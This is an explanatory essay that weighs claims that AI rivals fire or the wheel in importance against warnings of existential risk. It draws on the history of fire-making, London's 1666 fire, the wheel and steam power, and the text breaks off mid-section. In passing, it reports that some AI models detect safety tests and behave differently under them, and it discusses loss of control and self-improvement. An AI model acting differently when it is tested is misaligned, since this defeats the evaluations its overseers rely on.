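# Whether Advanced AI Is a Discovery on the Scale of Fire or the Wheel, and Whether It Poses an Existential Risk

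## What the comparison with fire and the wheel claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computing techniques that aim to make machines behave intelligently. Since 2018 several prominent people in the field have compared it with fire, electricity and the wheel, and some of them have also warned that it could end humanity. These are separate claims, and either could be true without the other, but they often appear in the same interview and are easy to confuse. The first is about AI's importance in history, and the second is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

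*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press story published by ABC7 in September 2026, described how warnings from inside the industry had revived a long-running debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control. The comparison with fire has drawn less scrutiny than the claim about danger, although it is also a large claim.

### Who made the comparison, and in what words

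The comparison's best-known advocate is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. In January 2018 he told the television channel MSNBC and the technology site Recode that AI was "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire", as quoted in Computing's *Google boss Sundar Pichai claims that AI will be "more profound"*. Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018) reported the remark on 20 January. Pichai included danger in the comparison from the start. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*, recounts that Pichai said of fire, "Well, it kills people, too," and added that people had learned to harness it but had to overcome its downsides.

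Four days later, at Davos, Pichai dropped the "I don't know" and called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" (World Economic Forum, *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google*, 2018). He was optimistic about the outcome, but called the risks important and wanted international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement to manage them. He repeated the comparison at Davos in 2020 and on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023.

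By June 2025 Pichai had been making this claim for seven years, and an interviewer asked whether AI might one day rank as the greatest boost to productivity in 12,000 years. "I have to back myself," he answered, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He then conceded that people tend to overrate whatever they are living through, and said that after having surgery he had thought anaesthesia must be the greatest invention of all. But he held to the claim, arguing that AI is improving very fast, that nobody can see its ceiling, and that it can speed up the making of new things, including better AI. This last possibility, which has no parallel in fire, is usually called recursive self-improvement: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.

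In his prepared speeches, Pichai makes a weaker claim, comparing AI with other changes in our lifetimes rather than in all of human history. At a summit in Paris in 2025, he called AI "the most profound shift of our lifetimes", bigger than personal computing or mobile phones, according to Google's *The AI Action Summit*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he called it the "biggest platform shift of our lifetimes", as IANS's *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* reported. The June 2025 interview falls between the two speeches, so the difference seems to reflect the occasion more than a change of mind.

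The comparison with the wheel comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies present-day AI. In March 2023 he told CBS News that AI was "comparable in scale with the Industrial Revolution or electricity — or maybe the wheel" (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton, alumnus Nick Frosst discuss impact and potential of new AI*). He was more careful in December 2025, writing in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* that AI was more impactful than computers or the internet and "perhaps, comparable to the Industrial Revolution", only much faster. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has gone further, saying that AI able to match people across most mental work could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

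These are forecasts, and none of the speakers attached a measurement to them. Pichai and Hassabis run businesses that gain when people believe AI is important, and Hinton still worked with Google in March 2023. They know the technology well, so their forecasts shouldn't be dismissed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people with nothing at stake.

### How large a change "like fire" implies

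*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) opens with Pichai's 2020 version of the remark and tries to give such talk a definite meaning. It starts from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, which has much room to improve, comes to be used widely for many purposes, and leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Nuclear weapons do not qualify, yet they permanently changed warfare and diplomacy. The paper therefore rates technologies by breadth (how many parts of life they change) and extremity (how large the change is), and distinguishes three levels of change.

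- Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, such as war or education, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- The middle level, which the paper calls simply "transformative AI", would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A broad rise in economic productivity would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI would do all that and also bend the long-run measures of human welfare and progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

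The labels can be confusing because most writers use the plain term "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put at the top level. These writers follow Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined the term by comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. This more common sense, AI that changes society about as much as one of those two revolutions did, is also the more useful one.

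The paper does not assign fire to a level. Economists who list general-purpose technologies tend to begin with the domestication of plants and treat fire as an earlier development on which everything else rests. Their lists include the wheel and electricity. If cooking, warmth and the settlement of cold places count as a radical change in human life, and it is hard to see why they would not, then "like fire" implies the top level and "more profound than fire" implies something beyond it. "Like electricity" implies only the middle level. Hinton's 2023 sentence therefore combines comparisons of different sizes. His 2025 phrase is more cautious because it includes "perhaps", but it still implies the top level.

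Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution alone. Plant domestication and steam power may have started those revolutions, but it took clusters of inventions and social changes to complete them. The researchers allow that AI may be a partial exception, because it is less a single technology than a method that produces many, from language systems to robots.

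An early, blunter objection to Pichai came from Computing, which pointed out that mastery of fire helped humans to evolve and to move into colder climates, and that neural networks do not run without electricity. But every invention depends on older ones, so by the reasoning about electricity, nothing new could ever outrank anything old. The objection does reveal an ambiguity in "profound". If it means hardest to do without today, electricity is clearly more profound than AI, since losing it would disable hospitals and trade as well as AI. Pichai's claim is about how much AI will eventually change, which no one can check yet. That depends largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and on complements, the other things a technology needs before it is useful, such as roads for carts or retrained staff for software.

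All three levels share what the paper calls practical irreversibility, meaning that once the change has happened, no group, however motivated, has the knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity qualifies because trying to abolish it now would probably kill great numbers of people. Irreversibility alone does not make a change important or bad. The QWERTY keyboard layout, for example, dates from 1878 and is not going away, though most people who study it think it is a poor one. If AI really resembles fire or electricity, people will not be able to get rid of it after finding out what it does, a caution that the quotations mostly leave out. That is a reason to take care over early choices, but it falls well short of a reason to expect extinction.

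### What AI systems are and what they can do

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most current models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units to improve the network's output. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) explains that a language model learns to predict the next word in a sequence. Training on this simple-sounding task has produced systems that can handle a wide range of others. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. For example, an agent can book a flight that a chatbot might only explain how to book. Frontier AI companies are the firms that develop the most capable models of their time.

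By December 2026 the strongest of these systems write and repair software, prove new results in mathematics, produce images, audio and video, and work through long tasks as agents. Specialised systems predict protein structures and drive cars through San Francisco traffic. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which summarises a scientific review supported by more than 30 countries, reports that an AI agent placed among the top 5% of teams in a major security competition in 2025. The review also found that AI systems discover software flaws that criminals can exploit, and that some kinds of error, such as invented facts, had become less common. It found that some models can tell a safety test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which matters because developers have to test a model to know how it will behave.

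Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, even without malice. Burden and colleagues give the example of a system tasked with finding a cure for cancer that treats forced experiments on people as acceptable. Misalignment is more worrying in more capable systems. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, and loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Neither follows from misalignment alone. If people can still switch off a misaligned system, it causes a nuisance or, at worst, an accident.

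### Importance without danger, and danger without importance

History has examples of widely used technologies that don't threaten human survival, and of technologies that threaten it but aren't widely used. The table sorts technologies by both measures.

| | No danger of extinction | Extreme danger |
|---|---|---|
| Broad use across society | The wheel; AI, if the sceptics about danger are right | AI, if the warnings are right |
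| Narrow use | A minor gadget, such as an electric tin opener | Nuclear weapons |

Even AI's place in the top row is disputable, because it depends on widespread use that has not happened yet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI in surveillance or drone swarms could permanently change policing or war without changing the rest of life as much, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons than the wheel.

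People combine the two claims in different ways. Hinton makes both, but as answers to different questions. When CBS asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said "it's not inconceivable". The fuller transcript on the web forum LessWrong, *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, shows him first joking that the odds were between "naught percent and 100 percent", then adding that sensible people would try to prevent it and that he worried about a political system in which everybody had to be sensible. By May 2025 he was putting the risk of AI taking control at 10% to 20%, according to FOX 5 NY's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* that James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, takes existential risks seriously but rejects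 forecasts of mass job losses.

So the claims are logically independent, but in the case of AI they rest on some of the same facts. Pichai's best reason for ranking AI above fire was that it might improve itself. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good used that possibility to argue that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Anyone who thinks AI is important because it might improve itself must at least explain why that condition will hold, while someone who compares AI to the wheel because it has many uses doesn't need to.

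### What it means to say the danger is overstated

People who think talk of near-term danger is exaggerated may mean that the danger is unlikely, that it is far off, or that other problems deserve the attention. Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, made the first two points in CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In* (2023). He did not think that the technology of the time naturally led to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work), or that anyone was close to it.

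In the same broadcast, Hinton said general-purpose AI was perhaps 20 years away or less, whereas until recently he had thought it was 20 to 50 years away. He said it was reasonable to worry already, although nothing of the kind would happen "in the next year or two". Whether that worry is premature depends on how long the preparations take, not only on how far off the danger is. If it takes fifteen years to learn how to control such systems, a danger twenty years off is fairly close.

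The complaint about attention is different because a person can make it while accepting that the risk is real. According to CBS News, the bigger issue for Hinton in 2023 was that AI could give a handful of companies or governments an incredible amount of power. Evidence about how likely extinction is would not settle the matter for someone who thinks that effort spent on present harms does more good. Persuading them would require comparing what each kind of effort achieves.

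Pichai's position fits none of the three exactly. Asked in 2025 for his p(doom), industry slang for the probability that AI destroys civilisation, he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic, because if the danger really were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he calls this a "self-modulating" aspect of the problem. His optimism depends on people seeing the danger while there is still time to act, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether smaller changes would come before radical change and serve as warnings. It also depends on people believing the warnings. If most of them conclude that the danger is overstated, they may never unite to prevent it.

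## Fire: how people learned to live with a dangerous discovery

Fire is the oldest technology that people compare AI with, and it has the longest record of accidents. Optimists about AI often point out that fire has killed a great many people, yet humanity learned to manage it and gained far more from it than it lost. Whether the same should hold for AI depends on how people learned to manage fire, and especially on how much harm each mistake did.

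### From wildfires to fire-making

Early humans probably began by using wildfires. Later they learned to carry fire and keep it burning, and later still to make it. The oldest possible traces, from Chesowanja and Koobi Fora in Kenya, are 1.4 to 1.6 million years old. Others come from two South African caves (roughly 1 million to 800,000 years ago) and a lakeside in Israel (about 780,000 years ago). Davis, Hatch and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest evidence of making fire*, warn that all these traces are hard to interpret because natural fires and campfires can leave much the same remains.

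People who relied on natural fire had to wait for lightning, which is seasonal and unpredictable, and then spend time feeding and carrying the fire when they could have been hunting or gathering. People who could light a fire at will escaped most of that work, which is why archaeologists care when the skill appeared. Until 2025, the oldest direct evidence of fire-making was a few dozen handaxes from Neanderthal sites in France, about 50,000 years old, with wear marks like those left by striking pyrite. Pyrite, or fool's gold, is an iron mineral that sparks when struck against flint.

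The new evidence comes from Barnham in Suffolk, eastern England, where a land surface more than 400,000 years old survives in a disused clay pit. Davis and colleagues had to show that something had burned there, that people had tended the fire, and that they had lit it.

The burning is the easiest part to establish. The team found a patch of reddened silt about 55 by 30 centimetres and up to 8 centimetres thick. Its colour came from haematite, an iron mineral that forms when iron-rich sediment gets hot, and the haematite had formed where it was found. Infrared measurements showed that some of the sediment had reached over 750 °C.

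To find out whether people had tended the fire, the researchers heated local sediment in a laboratory and compared its magnetic properties with those of the patch. The closest match came after 12 or more heatings of four hours each, and a wildfire is unlikely to return to the same small spot a dozen times. The match was imperfect, perhaps because unheated clay had washed in later, so Davis and colleagues conclude that there were repeated fires but do not say how many. Chemical residues in the patch suggested that wood had burned locally, unconnected with the region's wildfires. About three quarters of the stone artefacts nearby, including four shattered handaxes, had heat damage. Hasnath (2025), in *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds*, reports that ruling out wildfire took four years.

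The case that people lit the fires rests on two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that is very rare in the area. Geologists had examined more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region and found no pyrite, and the chalk layer most likely to contain it lies about 70 metres below Barnham. Davis and colleagues infer that someone brought the pieces from elsewhere to strike sparks.

This is the least secure step, because neither piece lay in the burnt patch. One was beside heated flint about 45 metres away, and the other was on top of the old soil and may have moved. Wil Roebroeks, a Leiden archaeologist who studies prehistoric fire, praised the analysis but said in Metcalfe's *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (2025) that the team "seem to be stretching the evidence". Dennis Sandgathe of Simon Fraser University, who doubts many claims of this kind, found the paper "quite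 compelling" but thought fire-making must have been extremely rare at that date. It is also uncertain who the fire-makers were. Skulls from other sites suggest early Neanderthals, but the team cannot exclude an older species, *Homo heidelbergensis*. It seems safe to say that people kept fires at Barnham about 400,000 years ago, and they probably lit them too.

### What fire changed

Fire gave people warmth, light after dark and protection from predators, and it let them live in colder places. Cooking made roots and meat safer to eat by breaking down toxins and killing germs. Fire also made other technologies possible. People heated birch bark to make a tar that fixed stone points to spears, and much later, metalworking depended on fire.

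Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, has made the boldest claim about fire's effects, that cooking enabled larger brains. Cooked food yields more energy and takes less work to digest, and brains use a lot of energy. Ancestors who cooked could therefore manage with smaller teeth and guts and support a bigger brain. Wrangham places this change near the origin of *Homo erectus*, almost two million years ago.

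The main objection is about timing. The oldest possible traces of fire are later than that and doubtful, and fire seems to have become widespread only between about 350,000 and 200,000 years ago. If people had already been cooking regularly for more than a million years, archaeologists might expect to find many more hearths. Wrangham's defenders can answer that the traces rarely last, and Barnham supports them, since it has hardly any charcoal and no ash. But early traces would also be scarce if cooking began late. Ségolène Vandevelde, an archaeologist who analysed the Barnham study for *Nature*, told Metcalfe that such an old skill at lighting fires implies that regular fire use is older still. This reduces the gap between the evidence and Wrangham's date for cooking, but some of the gap remains.

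Davis and colleagues claim more modestly that cooking on demand may have contributed to the growth in brain size between about 500,000 and 300,000 years ago. Even so, the causation could partly run the other way, since people with larger brains were presumably better at keeping fires going. If Wrangham is right, though, fire changed human bodies as well as human life, and anyone who calls AI "more profound than fire" is making a very strong claim. On any of these accounts, the change took thousands of generations, far longer than anyone expects AI's effects to take.

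### The Great Fire of London

In September 1666, London still had no fire brigade. According to the Insurance Museum in London, neighbours fought fires together with equipment that parish churches were supposed to store, and accidents with cooking, heating and lighting were common. Many people accepted fire as the will of God. The city had banned thatched roofs in 1212 after earlier fires, but most of its houses were still timber.

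The Great Fire of London began at a bakery after a dry summer, and a gale spread it. Porter (2016), in *London's Great Fire and its Aftermath*, calls it the most destructive fire in any West European city before the modern era. In four days it burned 373 acres inside the city walls, about 85% of the walled area, and another 63 acres outside. It destroyed 13,200 houses and left 70,000 to 80,000 people homeless. The University of Oxford's *Facing up to catastrophe* puts the total loss at £8 million to £10 million. Few deaths were recorded. The wind dropped on Tuesday night, and the fire was out by Thursday morning.

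The response came at very different speeds:

| Response | Date | Time since the fire |
|---|---|---|
| A special court begins settling disputes over rebuilding | February 1667 | Under 6 months |
| Parliament has passed two Acts that let rebuilding start | By March 1667 | About 6 months |
| London's first fire insurance office opens | About 1680 | About 14 years |
| Rebuilding of the burnt area ends | 1710s | Nearly 50 years |
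| Insurers merge their separate fire brigades | 1833 | 167 years |
| London gets a publicly run fire brigade | 1866 | 200 years |

The new building rules required brick or stone instead of timber, and set wall thickness and house height according to the street. The rules were expensive to follow. Replacing the houses took nearly 400 million bricks, according to Archer's *The Great Fire of London*, and builders had to set up new brickworks around the city to supply them. Architects proposed grander street plans, but there was no money to buy the land and no time to wait. Londoners put up almost 3,000 houses in the first three years, Sky History reports, mostly on the old layout. They eventually rebuilt only about 9,000, according to the Museum of London.

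The special court, called the Fire Court, also decided who would pay. Tenants' contracts made them liable for repairs and for rent on houses that no longer existed, but the judges could cancel those contracts and divide the cost according to what each side could afford. The court sat until September 1672. *How the Great Fire of London created insurance* (Read, 2016) traces modern property insurance to the same disaster. Insurance spread the cost of a fire over many households and gave companies a financial reason to put fires out. The companies hired private fire crews, which eventually became London's fire brigade.

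The record partly supports the optimists. London suffered an enormous loss, recovered and became more resistant to fire. But although everybody already knew that timber burns, the essential reforms came after the disaster, some of them generations later.

### Why people could learn from fire

Fires happen often, so people can compare them and learn what makes some worse than others. They are also local. The fire of 1666 stopped at the edge of the city and left most of England untouched, so Parliament could still pass laws, the countryside could supply bricks and food, and merchants still had customers elsewhere. People who had survived the fire wrote the new rules to prevent another. A failure that killed everyone or permanently took power away from people would leave nobody able to write new rules.

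Fire is also fairly easy to understand. It needs fuel, heat and air, and removing any one of them puts it out. People knew most of this from experience long before chemists could explain it. Fire can spread unpredictably, but it has no aims. It doesn't learn from the people fighting it or behave differently when watched, so a brick wall that stops one fire will usually stop the next one like it.

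AI systems differ on both points. Developers cannot tell why a neural network produces a given output by inspecting its millions of connections the way an engineer reads a blueprint, and a capable agent may find a way round an obstacle. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a safety measure that works in a test may fail afterwards, a problem that does not arise when testing a brick wall against fire.

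People can still adapt to an opponent who plans, as long as the opponent's early successes are small. Criminals plan, and societies have limited the damage they do. In July 2023 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave the example of emails from a supposed Nigerian prince who promised a fortune. Email users fell for them for years, but most eventually learned to be suspicious, and as the frauds became cleverer, many of their targets did too. They had the chance to learn because the frauds were frequent and each took money from a limited number of people, which left plenty of others to learn from them.

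### "We've done it before"

Gates generalised from such cases in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, writing that AI was not the first innovation to bring new threats that people had to control, and that "We've done it before." His main example was the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and instead of banning cars, people introduced speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving. Pichai had drawn the same lesson from fire five years earlier.

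Gates never claimed that this would happen by itself. In the essay, he asked governments to build expertise, companies to protect privacy and reduce bias, and countries to consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. He also expected AI to help with the problems it causes, for instance by detecting fake videos and finding software flaws before criminals do.

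The essay covered only risks that were "already present or soon will be", such as deepfakes, fraud, job losses and cyberattacks. Gates set aside AI that could learn any subject or task, and asked without answering what would happen if such a system's goals conflicted with humanity's. Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, points out that Gates had signed a public statement earlier that year calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that he still owned part of Microsoft, one of the biggest investors in the AI company OpenAI. The essay is the most widely read version of the argument from past technologies, but people who quote it against existential risk are applying it to a question Gates left out.

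Gates has since largely given up the comparison. His August 2026 essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, called for planning to start at once. In an abridged version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he called analogies with past innovations "misleading" because people have no experience of a technology that spreads so quickly or "can think and move like a human". American workers moved from farms to offices over several generations, and the new jobs needed human thought, which AI can replace. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), Gates said that on the present course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

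Most of this concerns work, inequality and misuse. Gates also listed control of AI among the risks that were flashing yellow or red, but this does not show that he now believes AI will probably kill everyone. The point about speed weakens the comparison with fire even for ordinary harms. London took 14 years to get fire insurance and two centuries to get a public fire brigade, but the hazard changed slowly during that time. Institutions that adapted to AI at that pace would always be preparing for systems that were many years out of date.

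### When one mistake may be final

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses the history of fire to reach the opposite conclusion. Tegmark accepts that trial and error worked in the past, when people invented the fire extinguisher after misusing fire and the seat belt after crashing cars. But in NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), Tegmark called trial and error an "awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, where a single mistake would be unacceptable. The alternative is to look beforehand for everything that could go wrong, as the Apollo programme did before sending astronauts to the Moon. Tegmark calls this safety engineering rather than scaremongering.

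In *Life 3.0*, also from 2017, Tegmark argues that accidents with past technologies were few and limited enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm. As technology becomes more powerful, he argues, it will reach a point where one accident could outweigh all the benefits, so people should rely less on reacting to accidents and more on preventing them. Society already spends more on safety for nuclear reactors than for mousetraps.

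A small calculation shows how much depends on this. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose people will have 20 serious failures with advanced AI before they learn to handle it competently, and that each has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of surviving one failure is 0.99. The chance of surviving all 20 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82. That leaves an 18% chance of ruin, even though any single failure would almost certainly have been survivable. Other assumptions give very different answers:

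| Chance that each of the 20 failures is unrecoverable | Total chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| Zero, as with house fires | Zero |
| 0.1% every time | 2% |
| 1% every time | 18% |
| 1% the first time, then half as much after each failure | 2% |
| 0.1% the first time, rising by 0.1 points each time to 2% | 19% |

Fire is weak evidence for the optimists, as the first row shows. House fires could not end humanity, however many there were, so people could make as many mistakes as they needed to learn. The history of fire shows that people learn from failures they survive, but not whether they would survive the failures of another discovery. The calculation is not evidence for the pessimists either, because the 1% is invented.

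A critic would first dispute the risk assigned to each failure, since no technological accident has ever wiped out humanity and there is no record to estimate it from. A critic who thinks the risk is one in a million per failure gets a total of about one in 50,000. The critic would also object to holding the risk constant, since people learn from a failure in order to make the next one less dangerous. If each failure halves the risk, the total falls from 18% to 2%. Tegmark's side can reply that the systems will also be growing more powerful, which could raise the risk faster than learning lowers it, as in the last row. Which side is right depends largely on whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones.

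The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent, like rolls of a die, but they may not be. Suppose the 1% comes from doubt about a single fact, such as whether AI systems could ever overpower people. If they could, the first failure might be fatal, and if they could not, all 20 are survivable. The total chance of ruin is then 1%, however many failures there are.

The economist Robin Hanson also disputes the argument's premise. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that technology has mostly improved gradually, with no team far ahead of the rest, and that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before trying to prevent them. Tegmark's worst case requires an exception, in which one system improves itself from below human level to far above it within days. Hanson finds little argument in the book for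 expecting this, and notes that humans, the nearest precedent, took roughly a million years to take over the world.

Later progress has not settled this dispute. Hanson doubted that a simple, general design would quickly lead to skill at many particular tasks, and training on next-word prediction has since come closer to that than the review suggested. But it took enormous amounts of text and computing power, and the systems improved over years and many models, which fits Hanson's picture better than Tegmark's. Gradual progress supports the optimists' case because it lets people learn from smaller failures before larger ones occur. The danger remains, however, if the early failures are misleading or companies carry on despite them.

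Hanson also objects that prevention has drawbacks. Tegmark offers nuclear reactors as a model of taking care in advance, but Hanson thinks excessive regulation of that kind has arguably killed nuclear power. If so, people lost a source of energy to avoid accidents they might have learned to handle. The possibility of an unrecoverable mistake is a good reason to put more effort into prevention than people ever did with fire, but how much more depends on the size of the risk, which can't be estimated from the history of fire.

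## The wheel and electricity: how important inventions spread, and how far AI has got

Fire is useful wherever there is something to burn, but the wheel and the electric motor did little until people had built or rearranged a good deal around them. Their history suggests that such complements determine how much an invention matters, a hypothesis worth testing when judging the claim about AI's importance.

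### The wheel

Nobody knows who invented the wheel. In 2016 Richard Bulliet, a historian at Columbia University, proposed that copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains of eastern Europe did. Live Science's *1st wheel was invented 6,000 years ago in the Carpathian Mountains* lists this as one of three theories. Bulliet later worked with two engineers to find out whether the theory made mechanical sense, and they dated the invention to as early as 3900 BC.

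*Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) supposes that the miners began with loose rollers under a load of ore. Once the load has passed over a roller, someone has to carry the roller round to the front, which is awkward in a narrow tunnel. Sockets under the ore basket would have kept the rollers in place. The rollers would then have rubbed against the sockets, but miners could smooth and grease those surfaces, and grooves in the roller would have held the grease. As the grooves widened and merged, the middle of the roller became an axle and its ends became wheels.

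A thin axle makes a cart much easier to push. When friction is low, the force needed is roughly:

weight of the cart × friction between axle and socket × (axle radius ÷ wheel radius)

Pushing a 100-kilogram cart on plain rollers in sockets takes about as much force as lifting 30 kilograms, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.3, which is plausible for wood on wood. If the cart instead has wheels and an axle a tenth of their diameter, pushing it takes about as much force as lifting 3 kilograms.

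The formula leaves out the ground, so it works only where the floor is firm and level. On this theory, the wheel's first complement was the mine, where miners could cut such a floor themselves. A tunnel can also be straight, which suited the earliest carts because their wheels were fixed to the axles, making them hard to turn. Rollers need the same conditions, as James told Georgia Tech (2024).

The physical evidence is more than 150 clay drinking mugs in the shape of four-wheeled wagons, which the Boleráz people of the Carpathian region were making by 3600 BC. The mugs have wheels fixed to their axles and no trace of a yoke, and some have grooved sides that look like basketwork. These features would suit an ore cart that people pushed by hand, but Alacoque and colleagues concede that there is no direct evidence of rollers in the region. They also wrote a program that turned a solid roller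 into a wheel and axle in 776 small steps. Because they had looked for a starting shape and a goal that would produce this result, the program demonstrates only a possible route, and the real one may have been different.

Making rollers takes only an axe, but a wheel and axle are harder to make because the parts must be round and fit closely. One common explanation for the wheel's late arrival is that carpenters first needed copper chisels. The wheel then spread fast. Between about 3500 and 3000 BC, wagons or pictures of them appear from northern Germany and Poland to Mesopotamia and the steppe north of the Black Sea, so close in time that the dates alone don't show where wagons originated. The oldest surviving wheel, from a marsh near Ljubljana in Slovenia, is 5,100 to 5,350 years old. Farmers in many of these places already had oxen to pull carts and harvests to carry.

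Mesoamerican craftsmen in what is now southern Mexico put wheels on small figurines, including a dog, long before Europeans arrived, but archaeologists have found no carts there. The region had no horses or oxen to pull them, and porters could use steep paths that a cart could not.

The Middle East is a stranger case because it had wheels, roads and draught animals but largely gave up carts. In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), Bulliet traced the change to the later Roman period and the centuries after it, when herders had developed a better camel saddle. Camels need no roads or timber for wagons, and one person can lead several. Under the price list that the Roman emperor Diocletian issued in 301, moving a load by camel cost about a fifth less than moving the same weight by wagon.

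The Mexican figurines fit the rule about complements, but the camel doesn't, since the cart had everything it needed and still lost to a cheaper rival. The wheel remained important after the cart was lost, because potters and millers went on using it. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* lists presses, lathes and spinning wheels among the wheel's other descendants. Much of the wheel's importance came from how many things besides carts people could make with rotation.

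### Why steam and electricity took so long

Economists include that variety of uses in their definition of a general-purpose technology. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses a version with four conditions: room to improve, wide adoption, many uses, and many complements, including other inventions. Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian, then measured how long steam took to make a difference to the British economy after James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769.

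| Period | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower at the end of the period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | £20.4 | 0.01% a year |
| 1800–1830 | £20.4 | 0.02% a year |
| 1830–1850 | £13.4 | 0.20% a year |
| 1850–1870 | £8.0 | 0.38% a year |
| 1870–1910 | £4.0 | 0.21% a year |

The costs are for a textile mill in a region with cheap coal, and the contributions include railways. Part of each contribution comes from investment in more engines, and part comes from cheaper power. Crafts calculated the part from cheaper power by multiplying the saving on each horsepower by the number of horsepower in use. From 1870 to 1910 the saving was £3.9 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that was £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output, which is about 0.05% a year over forty years. The figures at the top of the table are tiny because even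 a large saving on each horsepower adds little to national output when steam is not widely used. In 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

The early engines were partly responsible for the delay. Watt's design worked at low pressure and burned two and a half times as much coal for the same work as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, which needed better boilers. Crafts puts the lag for steam at about 80 years. The published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates the peak effect to about 100 years after Watt. The two figures are compatible because the period of peak effect began about 80 years after the patent and ended about 100 years after it.

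Crafts puts the lag for electricity at about 40 years, from the first commercial power stations to the main boost to American growth. This delay had more to do with buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners had to put machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, and had to keep the whole shaft turning even when only a few machines were working. The first electric motors just replaced the steam engine and drove the same shaft, which saved some fuel but left the work much as it had been.

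The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one no longer stopped the rest. But this often required a new building, so owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to wait. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose account Crafts follows, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half by 1919. Factory productivity surged over the next decade.

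*Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) found long lags before steam, electricity and computing raised productivity, though the lags seem to be getting shorter. By Crafts's figures, computing and communications added 0.68% a year to growth in American output per worker from 1974 to 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. The economist Robert Solow once joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but Crafts suggested that the real puzzle was perhaps why people had expected so much of computers.

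Railways suggest that complements often affect when an invention becomes important more than whether it does. A locomotive is useless without rails, but when investors expect a big enough return, they pay for whatever the invention lacks. Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s, and by 1855 its investment in railways was worth 30% of a year's national output. Draught animals were an exception in ancient Mexico, because no investment could have supplied oxen there.

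### How AI scores in late 2026

Few people would dispute that AI meets two of the four conditions. It has had plenty of room to improve, and people use it for many purposes, including programming, translation and medical research. Whether it has spread widely depends on who measures its spread and what they include.

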